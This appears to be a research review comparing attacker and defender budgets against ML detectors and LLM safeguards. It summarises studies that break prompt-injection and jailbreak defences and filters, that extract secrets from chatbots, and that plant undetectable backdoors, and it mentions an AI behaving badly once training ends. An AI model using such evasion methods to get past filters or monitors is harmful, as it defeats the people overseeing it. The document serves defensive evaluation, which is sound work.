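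Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss present this separation as formal evidence that spending more run-time computation on an input can improve robustness. But in experiments on real models, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that the extra computation helps more if the model has already had some robust training. The separation also doesn't carry over to learned detectors that give a yes-or-no verdict. There, the defender can build the run-time computation into the rule that flags inputs, which makes it a fixed defence that uses about the same total amount of computation.

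### When the supplier is the attacker

A company that buys a malware detector may have to worry about the people who trained it. They could plant a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs, known as triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Their game has four steps:

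1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

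The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing the original model, it could start with a backdoored model and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power does well if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. To check the model's answer on an input, the defender collects a sample of the model's answers on other inputs, learns a new model from them, and uses it to predict the answer. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the model. With d = 100 and changes to at most one input in 10 million, samples of about 2 million are small enough, and the defender errs at most about 0.015% of the time. If the attacker may change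 one input in 1,000, the proof gives no guarantee.

This method can take exponential time, and sometimes no polynomial-time method can replace it. Christiano and colleagues show this for general circuits, assuming that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that a program can be scrambled to hide how it works without changing what it does. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input, then scrambles the circuit. A defender with unlimited time would almost always recognise that input as the trigger, while a polynomial-time defender does hardly better than chance. Both defenders can see the complete circuit, so the difference is due entirely to computing power.

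Decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions used to classify an input. Changing the answer on very few inputs requires a long chain of questions, so the defender flags inputs that go through long chains. Suppose the tree has 1,000 endpoints and the attacker changed the answer on at most one input in a trillion. By flagging inputs that take more than 20 questions, the defender catches about 99.9% of triggers and wrongly flags about 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The check takes no longer than running the tree.

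Christiano and colleagues study the problem partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly when it notices that training is over. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody chooses that system's trigger at random.

The defender is worse off without a suspicious input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one with a tiny change, such as a few cents in the amount requested. The firm can use digital signatures to plant this kind of backdoor in any model, and a bank that can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor.

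For two specific training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank can't detect the backdoor even with the model's full description and the training data. The firm follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A model can therefore be indistinguishable from a robust one by any efficient test, even though every input has a small change that makes the model misclassify it. This means an evaluator with limited computing power can't always certify robustness from the finished model.

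The bank has some remedies that don't require detection. It can supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm used them, though producing the proof takes the firm much more computation than training the model. It can also add random noise to each application before the model reads it, which can cancel a small change. But a firm that knows how much noise to expect can make its backdoor rely on larger changes.

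### Filters that are weaker than the model they guard

Chatbot companies often use a small, fast model to check the prompts that go to a larger one, because running a second large model on every prompt would be expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The paper also proves that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

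Ball and colleagues prove that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model. This result is narrower than their conclusion that companies can't make a model safe by adding filters from outside, because the models in the proofs behave in ways that Ball and colleagues themselves call contrived, and a company chooses which model it deploys. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. The practical lesson for an evaluator is to compare the filter's computing power with the model's, since prompts that only the model has enough computing power to interpret are a natural place to look for failures.

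### Constants, skill and motivation

Most of these theorems describe only how the required computation grows, ignoring constant factors. A defence that needs T² steps takes fewer steps than one that needs 1,000T if T is below 1,000, even though T² grows faster. An evaluator therefore can't use such theorems to calculate how much computation a particular attack needs, but researchers can measure it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does this by recording how much computation an attack on a language model uses before it reaches a chosen level of risk.

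The theorems also leave out human skill. They measure an attack by the circuit size of the finished program, so an attack that took five specialists a year to discover counts the same as one of the same size that a beginner found in an afternoon. This matters for detectors because people can reuse attack programs. After the specialists publish theirs, the beginner can run it with the computing power the theorem describes.

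Motivation affects the results only through T, which the theorems take as given. In the earlier example, where $1,000 of computing withstands an attacker who spends $10, a defender who prepares for an attacker with $1,000 needs $10 million. If that attacker expects to earn only $300 and won't spend more than that, $900,000 is enough. When the defender's cost grows with the square of the attacker's spending, overestimating that spending by a factor of 3.3 makes the defence 11 times as expensive.

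## Laboratory experiments with open and with measured attack budgets

Laboratory experiments can supply the measurements that the theorems leave out. In one kind, researchers use as much effort as they need to break published defences. In the other, they count the attacker's computation and sometimes the defender's too.

### Breaking published defences

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten published methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and got past all ten. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. This suggests that designers often test their own defences with attacks that are too weak.

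Nasr and colleagues, who give the attacker ample computing power on principle, did the same to twelve defences for chatbots and AI agents. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page so that an AI agent that reads it will act for the attacker instead of its user. Three defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three rely on extra training, four use a separate filter model, and two use a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

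Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. For example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and an adaptive search raised that rate to 96%.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. One method was an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times for each goal, though it usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. Against other defences, they trained a language model to attack, with 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a faulty automatic judge can't explain the results.

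The twelve defences are not a random sample. The automated search skipped systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text can't change such a plan and most of the test attacks would fail. Those systems suit fewer tasks, but their exclusion means the results apply only to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, including learned detectors.

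One of the twelve gives a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With one underlying model, the search reached 76% of its goals without knowing how MELON works, and 95% with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Secrecy lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

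### What the filter models added

The four filter models are learned detectors. Each one reads text on its way to or from the agent and flags what looks like an attack. Three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, Nasr and colleagues obtained these results:

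| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Goals reached by a fixed attack | Goals reached by adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard is the clearest example here of a misleading static test. It stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search still achieved 71% of the attacker's goals. The static test was not misleading in this way for PromptGuard and Model Armor, which barely reduced the success of the fixed attack either.

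An attack has to both get past the filter and persuade the agent, so a filter's effect should be measured against the results for an unprotected agent. Across four agents, PIGuard reduced the share of goals reached by 26 to 39 percentage points, and Model Armor by 10 to 19. PromptGuard reduced it by at most 6 points and the Protect AI filter by at most 10. With one agent, the search did slightly better against the Protect AI filter than with no filter, perhaps because the researchers left out some goals when they tested that filter.

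With PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Most operators would raise the filter's threshold rather than accept so much interference with harmless work. Nasr and colleagues consider it unclear whether the filters would keep even their small advantage at a practical false-positive rate. The search also used each filter's score as well as its verdict, and a real attacker might not have access to the scores.

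PIGuard raised the median number of queries for a successful attack from 13 to 46, or about three and a half times as many. This understates the increase, because the median leaves out goals that the search never reached. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent and PIGuard in place, the search failed on 51% of goals, so the median over all goals would be above 800 queries, compared with the published median of 82 for successes only. The researchers believe that a larger budget, such as several separate searches for each goal, would have overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance too.

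In the human contest, the comparison between people and the automated search depends on how attempts are counted. Both attacked 29 combinations of task, agent and defence. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. However, the result for people combines the attempts of a crowd, and the search had only one run at each combination. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

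The defences in the same contest look much stronger when success is counted by submission. With PromptGuard in place, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent. For five of the six agents, the rate was higher with the filter than without it. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who submitted what. Many submissions may have come from beginners or from people resending the same text. Participants who had already succeeded also had a reason to submit shorter versions, because shorter texts earned more points.

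### Counting both sides' computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether a provider or a spammer would benefit more if both doubled their computing power. They turned language models into classifiers, including spam filters with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Filters of every size were at least 98% accurate on unaltered email. The attacker had full access to the filter and could add a short string to each message.

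The attack success rate in this study is the share of correctly classified messages that the filter gets wrong after the attack. It is not exactly the rate at which spam gets through, because it also counts legitimate messages that the attack made look like spam, which doesn't help a spammer.

The defender used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself. In each round, the researchers attacked the current filter, added 200 of the resulting messages to a pool, and trained the filter on a mixture of attacked and unaltered mail. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

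To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. They plotted the defender's computation on adversarial training along the horizontal axis, and the computation that an attacker then needed to reach 2% along the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = kD^s,

where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, and k is a constant. If s is 1, the attack success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their computation. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attacker gains when both sides double. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

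The attacker's figure is the computation used on a single message, while the defender's is the total used to train a filter that protects every message, so a slope below 1 does not mean that attacking takes less computation than defending. In one comparison in the paper, an attack that used a millionth of the computation in the model's original training fooled the filter on half of the messages before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the original computation, an attack with the same computation as before fooled it on fewer than 10%. The entire defence used as much computation as attacks on ten messages. A spammer who needed a new attack for each message would soon use more computation than the provider, unless one disguise worked for many copies.

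The choice of 2% matters too, because a filter that takes little computation to beat 2% of the time can take a great deal to beat half the time. Howe and colleagues fitted their results with curves in which the odds of success, r/(1 − r) for a success rate r, grow as a power a of the attacker's computation. Going from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, which takes 49 times as much computation if a is 1, and 49², or about 2,400, times as much if a is 0.5.

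### Why larger models might favour the defender

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the largest models were much harder to fool than the smallest, but on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a filter with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Model size helped more when models were adversarially trained. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, although each round took more computation. Attacking them also took more computation, because every step of an attack involves running the model. Howe and colleagues found that the curves shifted with model size, so that the same amount of defensive computation forced attackers to use more computation against larger models. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it, even if the slope of each individual model's curve stayed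 below 1.

This is an extrapolation, and it leaves out the compute needed to run the filter, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A mail provider might find a larger filter too expensive to run on every message even if defending it cost little.

The defenders in these experiments also knew what kind of attack to expect, and had trained on strings at the end of a message. When the researchers placed the string 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their protection, but no model reliably did so when the string was at the beginning. The attacker's advantage in the comparison of computing budgets was also larger when the defender had trained on a different kind of attack. A spammer who moves second can choose a kind of attack that the provider did not train for, so the slopes for familiar attacks are probably too favourable to the defender.

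### Reading a risk-compute curve

*Risk Under Pressure* compares the computation used by attacks that work in very different ways. The researchers ran three attacks on language models, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. For each number of steps, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average computation it had used so far. They plotted the success rate against the computation to get a risk-compute curve, and summarised each curve by the amount of computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

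One example is Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. An attack that uses the model's internal calculations reached a 50% success rate at an average of 399.7 TFLOPs per request, where one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. An attack that uses ready-made templates needed 22.8 TFLOPs, about a seventeenth as much. After all ten steps, the first attack had succeeded on 73% of requests and the template attack on 94%. An attacker who could choose between them would use the templates, so 22.8 TFLOPs is the better guide to how well the model resists attack.

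Considering the template attack, which needs the least compute, also changes the conclusion about larger models. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed for the more intensive attack rose 20-fold, but the compute needed for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the compute the defender needs to run it rose much faster than the compute needed for the template attack.

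Safety training also had uneven effects. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the compute needed for the template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The attack that uses internal calculations never reached 50% against the original model within ten steps, but it did so against the safety-trained version at 189 TFLOPs. The researchers attribute this to training on attacks written in natural language, which this attack does not resemble.

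None of these costs would deter many attackers. Running the most expensive attack on all 200 requests took up to 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the template attack took at most an hour. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the most expensive attack costs at most 15 cents per request and the template attack at most 1.5 cents. The difference would matter to someone who wanted answers to a million requests rather than one.

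The absolute figures in TFLOPs need some caution. They include the computation of the model that judges each answer, which an attacker who read the answers personally would not need. The formula in *Risk Under Pressure* gives about 32 TFLOPs for a single judgement, more than the 22.8 that the paper reports for the template attack, so the reported figure can't be a simple sum over completed steps.

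All these results concern language models' own refusals, not separate detectors, but an evaluator could draw the same kind of curves for a detector by counting how often an attack gets past it. The researchers did not adapt any of the three attacks to a particular defence, and they expect adaptive attacks would make the models look weaker.

### Malware that adapts to its detector

When an attempt fails, a malware author may lose more than computing time, because the defender may find and delete the program. Luo (2026) studied this kind of loss in *Whetstones* by building an adaptive malware program and a detector and letting them respond to each other on an isolated network. The detector combines statistical checks with a very small language model (0.88 million parameters) that learns what normally happens on a computer and flags unusual events. The detector shuts down any malware it finds,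 so a variant succeeds if it is still running at the end of the round.

Against ordinary rule-based detection, the malware survived in all 12 combinations of variant and setting without causing any alerts, so the attacker could not learn which variants were better. In the next experiment, the new detector eliminated all nine variants. In a later experiment with eight variants and ten-minute rounds, one variant survived all three of its runs and another survived two of three.

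The experimenter did part of the search that produced the surviving variant, by letting two more features of the malware vary after seeing what limited the earlier variants. Luo nonetheless presents the variant as the product of blind selection. The experimenter also built both the malware and the detector, and a detector that does well against its designer's own malware may not do well against anyone else's.

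In the headline result, the detector flags 93% of the malware's activity with a false-positive rate of 3.84% on a newly added machine. However, the same version of the detector also has a total false-positive rate of 25% on harmless events. If one event in 10,000 were malicious, about one alarm in 400 would be genuine at the lower rate, and one in 2,700 at the higher. On a public dataset from an exercise in which people attacked a network of Windows computers, the detection rate ranged from 23% to 87% across six machines, and the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%.

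Luo also gives a useful way to express an attacker's budget as a number of actions. Suppose a detector flags a share b of harmless events and a larger share m of malicious ones. One flagged event proves little, but the excess becomes clear after about

N = (z₁ + z₂)² b(1 − b) / (m − b)²

events, where z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate that the defender will accept and z₂ on how certain the defender wants to be of catching the attacker. With b at 2.7%, m at 9%, a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a 90% chance of detection, N is about 240. An attacker who needs only 100 events to finish the job will probably get away with it.

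Working more slowly delays detection, but it delays the attacker's task by the same factor. The attacker gains much more by becoming harder to distinguish from harmless activity. If the attacker halves the gap between m and b, N quadruples to about 960. The formula assumes that the defender accumulates evidence for as long as necessary. A detector that starts again every few minutes may never collect 240 events from a slow attacker.

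### Does the defender learn 10,000 times faster?

Luo estimates that the defender can process trials 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as the attacker and argues that better algorithms will not reduce this advantage. If this were true of detectors in general, it would be a strong reason to doubt that attackers have more resources than defenders.

The comparison sets 884,000 logged harmless events, which the defender can use to train a detector as often as they like, against a ten-minute round in which the attacker learns only whether each variant survived. Dividing 884,000 by the eight variants gives about 110,000, and dividing it by the 77 results recorded in the whole study gives about 11,000. These figures roughly match the published range. Whether or not Luo calculated it this way, a logged event and a survival result are not comparable units.

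Harmless events teach the defender about normal behaviour, but not whether a new disguise would work. Both sides learn that only when the malware encounters the detector, and each encounter gives both of them one result, so neither side learns faster per encounter. The defender's much larger amount of data on normal behaviour is a real advantage, but having 10,000 times as much data does not mean it learns to win 10,000 times as fast.

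The attacker is also slow because they have to test malware on the defender's machines. Luo has published the detector's code and models, so anyone can now test variants on a private copy as fast as their own computers allow, without risking discovery. The estimate is more plausible for a detector that runs only on the defender's servers, where every trial exposes the attacker. But even in this laboratory, where the attacker had to test on live machines, a surviving variant appeared after three generations.

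### Combining the two designs

Experiments with unrestricted attacks test whether anyone can break a defence. Experiments with measured budgets estimate the resources needed to break it, but only as an upper limit, because somebody may find a more efficient attack than those the researchers tried. A researcher who had tried only the less efficient attack on Qwen2.5 7B would have overestimated the resources needed to reach 50% by a factor of 17. Unrestricted attacks help to correct such overestimates, because the attackers look for whatever works best against the particular defence.

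In both designs, failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. If 500 people and an 800-query search had all failed against PIGuard, the filter might have been secure, or the attackers might have missed an attack that works. Like the theorems, both designs usually leave out the hours experts spent inventing the attack.

Some newer studies combine the designs by adapting the attack to each defence but limiting the number of tries. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites for users. The attacker controlled a pop-up on the page, knew how the defence worked but not its parameters, and had at most ten rounds of queries to refine each attack. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm.

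The attacks reached an average of 91.87% of their goals across 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 configurations for agents that also read the page's code. Both averages include defences that only add warnings or examples to the agent's prompt, so they do not measure detectors alone. They do show that attackers do not always need unlimited computing power, since ten rounds and a description of the defence were enough to defeat most of these defences.

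Testing at a single limit still doesn't show how the success rate changes with more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results at three limits for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. On coding tasks, adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The slower growth suggests that some goals were much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

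Narisetty and colleagues also ran their own test of Progent, a defence that checks each action an agent proposes against rules about what the agent may do, rather than trying to recognise attacks. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. An adaptive attack that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small-scale data point consistent with rules being harder to beat than detectors, and leave stronger attacks for later work.

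The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is weaker evidence for Progent than it seems, because it may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. An adaptive attacker can reuse the fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.2% of the time, so a competent one should do at least that well.

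## Contests between human attackers and defenders

Public contests offer many people prizes for breaking the same defences, so a defence is less likely to look strong only because nobody attacked it well. Some contests also offer prizes for building defences. Because the organisers publish the rules and count the entries, contests come closest to an experiment on how the number of participants, their time and their incentives affect the results.

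### Malware detectors

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in 2019 with attackers only, and added a track for defenders a year later. According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), defenders had from 15 June to 23 July to submit a malware detector, and attackers had from 6 August to 18 September to evade the finished detectors. Each track offered $2,500 in cloud credits to the winner and $500 to the runner-up.

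A detector had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers received 50 malicious programs to alter, and the altered programs still had to work. Microsoft announced that attackers would see only the detectors' verdicts, but Apruzzese and colleagues report that attackers saw probabilities.

About 60 people registered for the contest described in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). CUJO AI, the security company that ran the contest, received only two working detectors and added a publicly available one. Five people got a working program past at least one of the three. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several classifiers with a defence against repeated probing. It stopped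 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. However, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who had built the other submitted detector, got all 50 malware programs past all three detectors.

A software fault in the last five days of the contest made it accept programs that crashed, so someone else at first seemed to win. The ranking changed once CUJO AI noticed the fault. An evaluator who doesn't check that altered malware still runs can easily make the same mistake.

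More than 120 people registered for the 2021 MLSEC contest, and six submitted detectors kept their false-positive rate below 1%. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. For the first time, nobody got a perfect score, but the leading contestants still got between 25 and 32 programs past all six detectors.

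Ceschin and Botacin won both tracks that year, and their attack achieved 196 evasions with 600 queries. If a query means one detector checking one file, they tested about 100 files, and even the best detector missed at least a quarter of them. On that reading, the miss rate for the best team was over 100 times the 0.2% rate for attackers in general. CUJO AI thinks that knowing their own detector gave the leading attackers a slight edge.

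### What a low query count cost

The 2021 contest also had a phishing track. CUJO AI built seven detectors for it, and no defenders competed. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. They could see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to a page, and they evaded a detector by getting that probability below 0.1. The ranking depended first on the number of evasions and then on the number of queries, and a public leaderboard showed both.

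Four teams achieved all 70 possible evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Checking ten pages against seven detectors once takes 70 queries, so the winners' 320 queries amounted to fewer than five full checks.

Apruzzese and colleagues show why the measure is misleading. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42. If we count every calendar day as a working day, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12, so saving 288 queries took 72 more person-days, or a quarter of a day per query. The real figure may be much lower, because nobody recorded the hours and the winners made their first submission only on day 31. The fourth team probably automated its search, which used many queries but little labour.

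The leaderboard also influenced the results by showing everyone, from day 12, that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the top two teams would probably not have reached such low counts without that target. A phisher has no such target, and would save queries only if they cost money or risked discovery.

### Chatbot secrets and planted emails

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which people competed as both attackers and defenders. Each defence had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. Defenders could add instructions, a short program that edited the chatbot's answers, and a language model that filtered them, so only some of the defences resembled learned detectors. The organisers tested whether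 the chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

Then 65 teams attacked the finished defences. They could practise without limit on copies that held different secrets, but in the scored round each chat with a defence took 50 points off the maximum of 1,050 for that defence. The top three teams in each role won cash and travel grants.

Attackers extracted a secret in 4% of 137,063 chats, and they broke every defence at least once. The best defences planted false secrets, which the best attackers learned to recognise. Two teams finished in the top three in both roles, so a lack of skill among the defenders is unlikely to explain why every defence was broken. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep trying until a filter fails, while the defender can't keep updating it.

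*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the organisers built the defences and the public attacked them. Contestants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send a message that its user had not requested. The organisers used three kinds of detector: a commercial text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model has changed task. They set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails in their calibration data. Contestants knew how the defences worked, saw which stage had stopped each email, and lost nothing by failing. The cash prizes rewarded teams for solving hard levels early.

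In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions over eight weeks, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Among emails that escaped detection, 4% made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 19% of those that the detectors caught. This suggests that disguising an attack often made it less effective, much as a spam email selling watches would be less effective without the word "watches".

The organisers then improved the detectors, blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks and ran a second phase, which drew another 110 teams. None of the 90,916 submissions got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the more resistant of the two models, but at least three teams got past it on Phi-3. The full set would also be hard to use in practice, because the combined detectors flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 real Enron emails.

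### A contest where the detectors came last

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the attackers had to commit first. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses "trojan" for what other researchers call a backdoor. In the evasive track, each team trained 200 small image classifiers with backdoors that had to work more than 97% of the time, and tried to hide the backdoors from existing detectors.

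The score was the probability that a detector would rate a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50%. This score doesn't require a threshold, and the contest set no limit on false positives. The strongest existing detector scored 94% on ordinary backdoors but 49% on the winning team's backdoors.

For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to train 500 backdoored networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Contestants from the detection track then ran their new detectors on all 1,000 networks. Existing detectors scored between 49% and 60%, but two teams scored 100% and a third scored 99.7%. Di Tang, who had also won the evasive track, achieved one of the perfect scores.

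The backdoors evaded the detectors that their designers tested them against, but not later ones. The result concerns small networks that recognise handwritten digits, so it doesn't conflict with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable.

Defenders also had larger prizes. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) lists a first prize of $10,000 for detection and $5,000 for evasion, with another $3,000 for the final round. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) lists 175 participants in the detection track and 66 in the evasive track. Many of them may have done little, since *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports at most 18 teams in the detection task.

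### Numbers, order or a single success

In the SaTML contest, a single attacking team would have been enough to break a typical defence about half the time. Each defence faced 27 teams on average, and 14 of them extracted a secret. Twice as many people registered for the malware contest in 2021 as in 2020, but perfect scores disappeared, perhaps because attackers had to beat six detectors instead of three.

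The number of attackers matters more when the defence is strong. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which 127 paid workers attacked language models, usually with 17 workers assigned to each target and a bounty of $510. Against a model with extra training and an output monitor, workers succeeded on 7.1% of their tasks. If 17 workers each had an independent 7.1% chance, at least one would succeed 71% of the time.

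The order of moves seems to explain more. Attackers beat every finished defence in the malware and SaTML contests, where they could try variants against each defence and the defenders could not respond. In the trojan contest, the defenders moved last and won. But attackers also moved last in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, and they failed against the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. By then, the defenders had learned from hundreds of thousands of earlier attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the second phase also had fewer teams and lasted only five weeks.

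How much one successful attack counts depends on the scoring. In the SaTML contest, extracting one secret was enough to break a defence. The trojan contest scored detectors across 1,000 networks, so missing one backdoor would hardly have affected the result. If one hidden backdoor had been enough for the attackers to win, the detector that scored 99.7% might have lost.

The trojan contest therefore differed from the others in all three respects, so it can't show which difference helped the defenders. Together, the contests suggest that attackers beat individual defences mainly because they could test variants against a fixed target. The attackers' numbers and the single-success rule help explain why no defence in the SaTML contest survived.

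A better experiment would keep the number of attackers and the scoring the same and let half of the defenders update their detectors midway. *ACEA* (2026) controls the number of players by matching one automated attacker with one automated defender for a set number of rounds, but a contest between automated players can't measure how much human effort either side needs.

### How most attempts can fail and every defence still fall

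"Most attempts failed" and "every defence was broken" are shares of different things. In the SaTML contest, 4% of chats succeeded, 51% of the pairings between a team and a defence produced at least one success, and 100% of the defences fell to somebody. The gap between attempts and attackers appears elsewhere too:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Attackers who succeeded against a given target |
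|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2024 | 4% | 51% |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | under 1% | 17% to 60% |
| *IH-Challenge*, trained model with monitor | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The LLMail-Inject range covers different defences of GPT-4o-mini on the most complex type of task, in which the planted email also had to make the assistant reveal a figure from another email. The text classifier was the weakest defence, and 60% of the teams that tried to beat it eventually did. The share was 32% for the language-model judge and 17% for all the defences together.

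Repeated attempts account for much of the gap, but some attempts were far more likely to succeed than others. The average SaTML pairing involved 116 chats. If each chat had independently had a 4% chance of success, 99% of pairings would have produced a success, but only 51% did. Some teams succeeded repeatedly against the same defence, while others never did.

The number of tries before a first success in LLMail-Inject varied just as widely. Teams that eventually succeeded averaged 89 tries against the text classifier and 506 against the judge, with a standard deviation larger than the average in both cases. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort a typical team would need.

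Some of the failures were not serious attacks. A language model classified 9,452 unique first-phase LLMail-Inject messages as not attacks and 23,911 as unclear. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that contestants sometimes sent messages just to see how a defence reacted. Counting these probes as failed attacks makes a defence look stronger, although they may have helped the sender break it later.

### What prizes reveal about motivation

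Equal prizes did not produce equal numbers of entries. CUJO AI had hoped for more than two detectors in 2020 but felt lucky to get two, since it was asking contestants for a working product of the kind that companies sell. Attackers could compete for the same $2,500 by altering existing programs, so in the terms of contest models, defenders needed more effort to compete for an equal prize.

Penalties for extra queries made attackers more careful. CUJO AI noticed that contestants submitted malware more slowly after it made the query count a tie-breaker. The detectors made 5,654 checks in that contest, or about 94 per registered person. LLMail-Inject had no such penalty and received about 550 submissions per participant, although emails are also much easier to write than working malware.

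The paid workers in *IH-Challenge* made an average of 33 attempts per task against the ordinary model and 52 against the model with extra training. *IH-Challenge* interprets the increase as greater effort, but workers who succeed early have little reason to continue, which lowers the average for an easy target. When the researchers added the monitor, workers succeeded less often but made only 43 attempts per task. Some may have decided that the bounty was no longer worth the effort.

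Volunteers often enter these contests for reasons other than the prize. The runner-up among the 2020 malware attackers, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, entered to learn about machine learning. Kaspersky's staff, who normally work on protection, wanted to try the attacker's role. Half of the 2021 contestants who answered a survey came from information security, so many of the attackers probably defend systems for a living.

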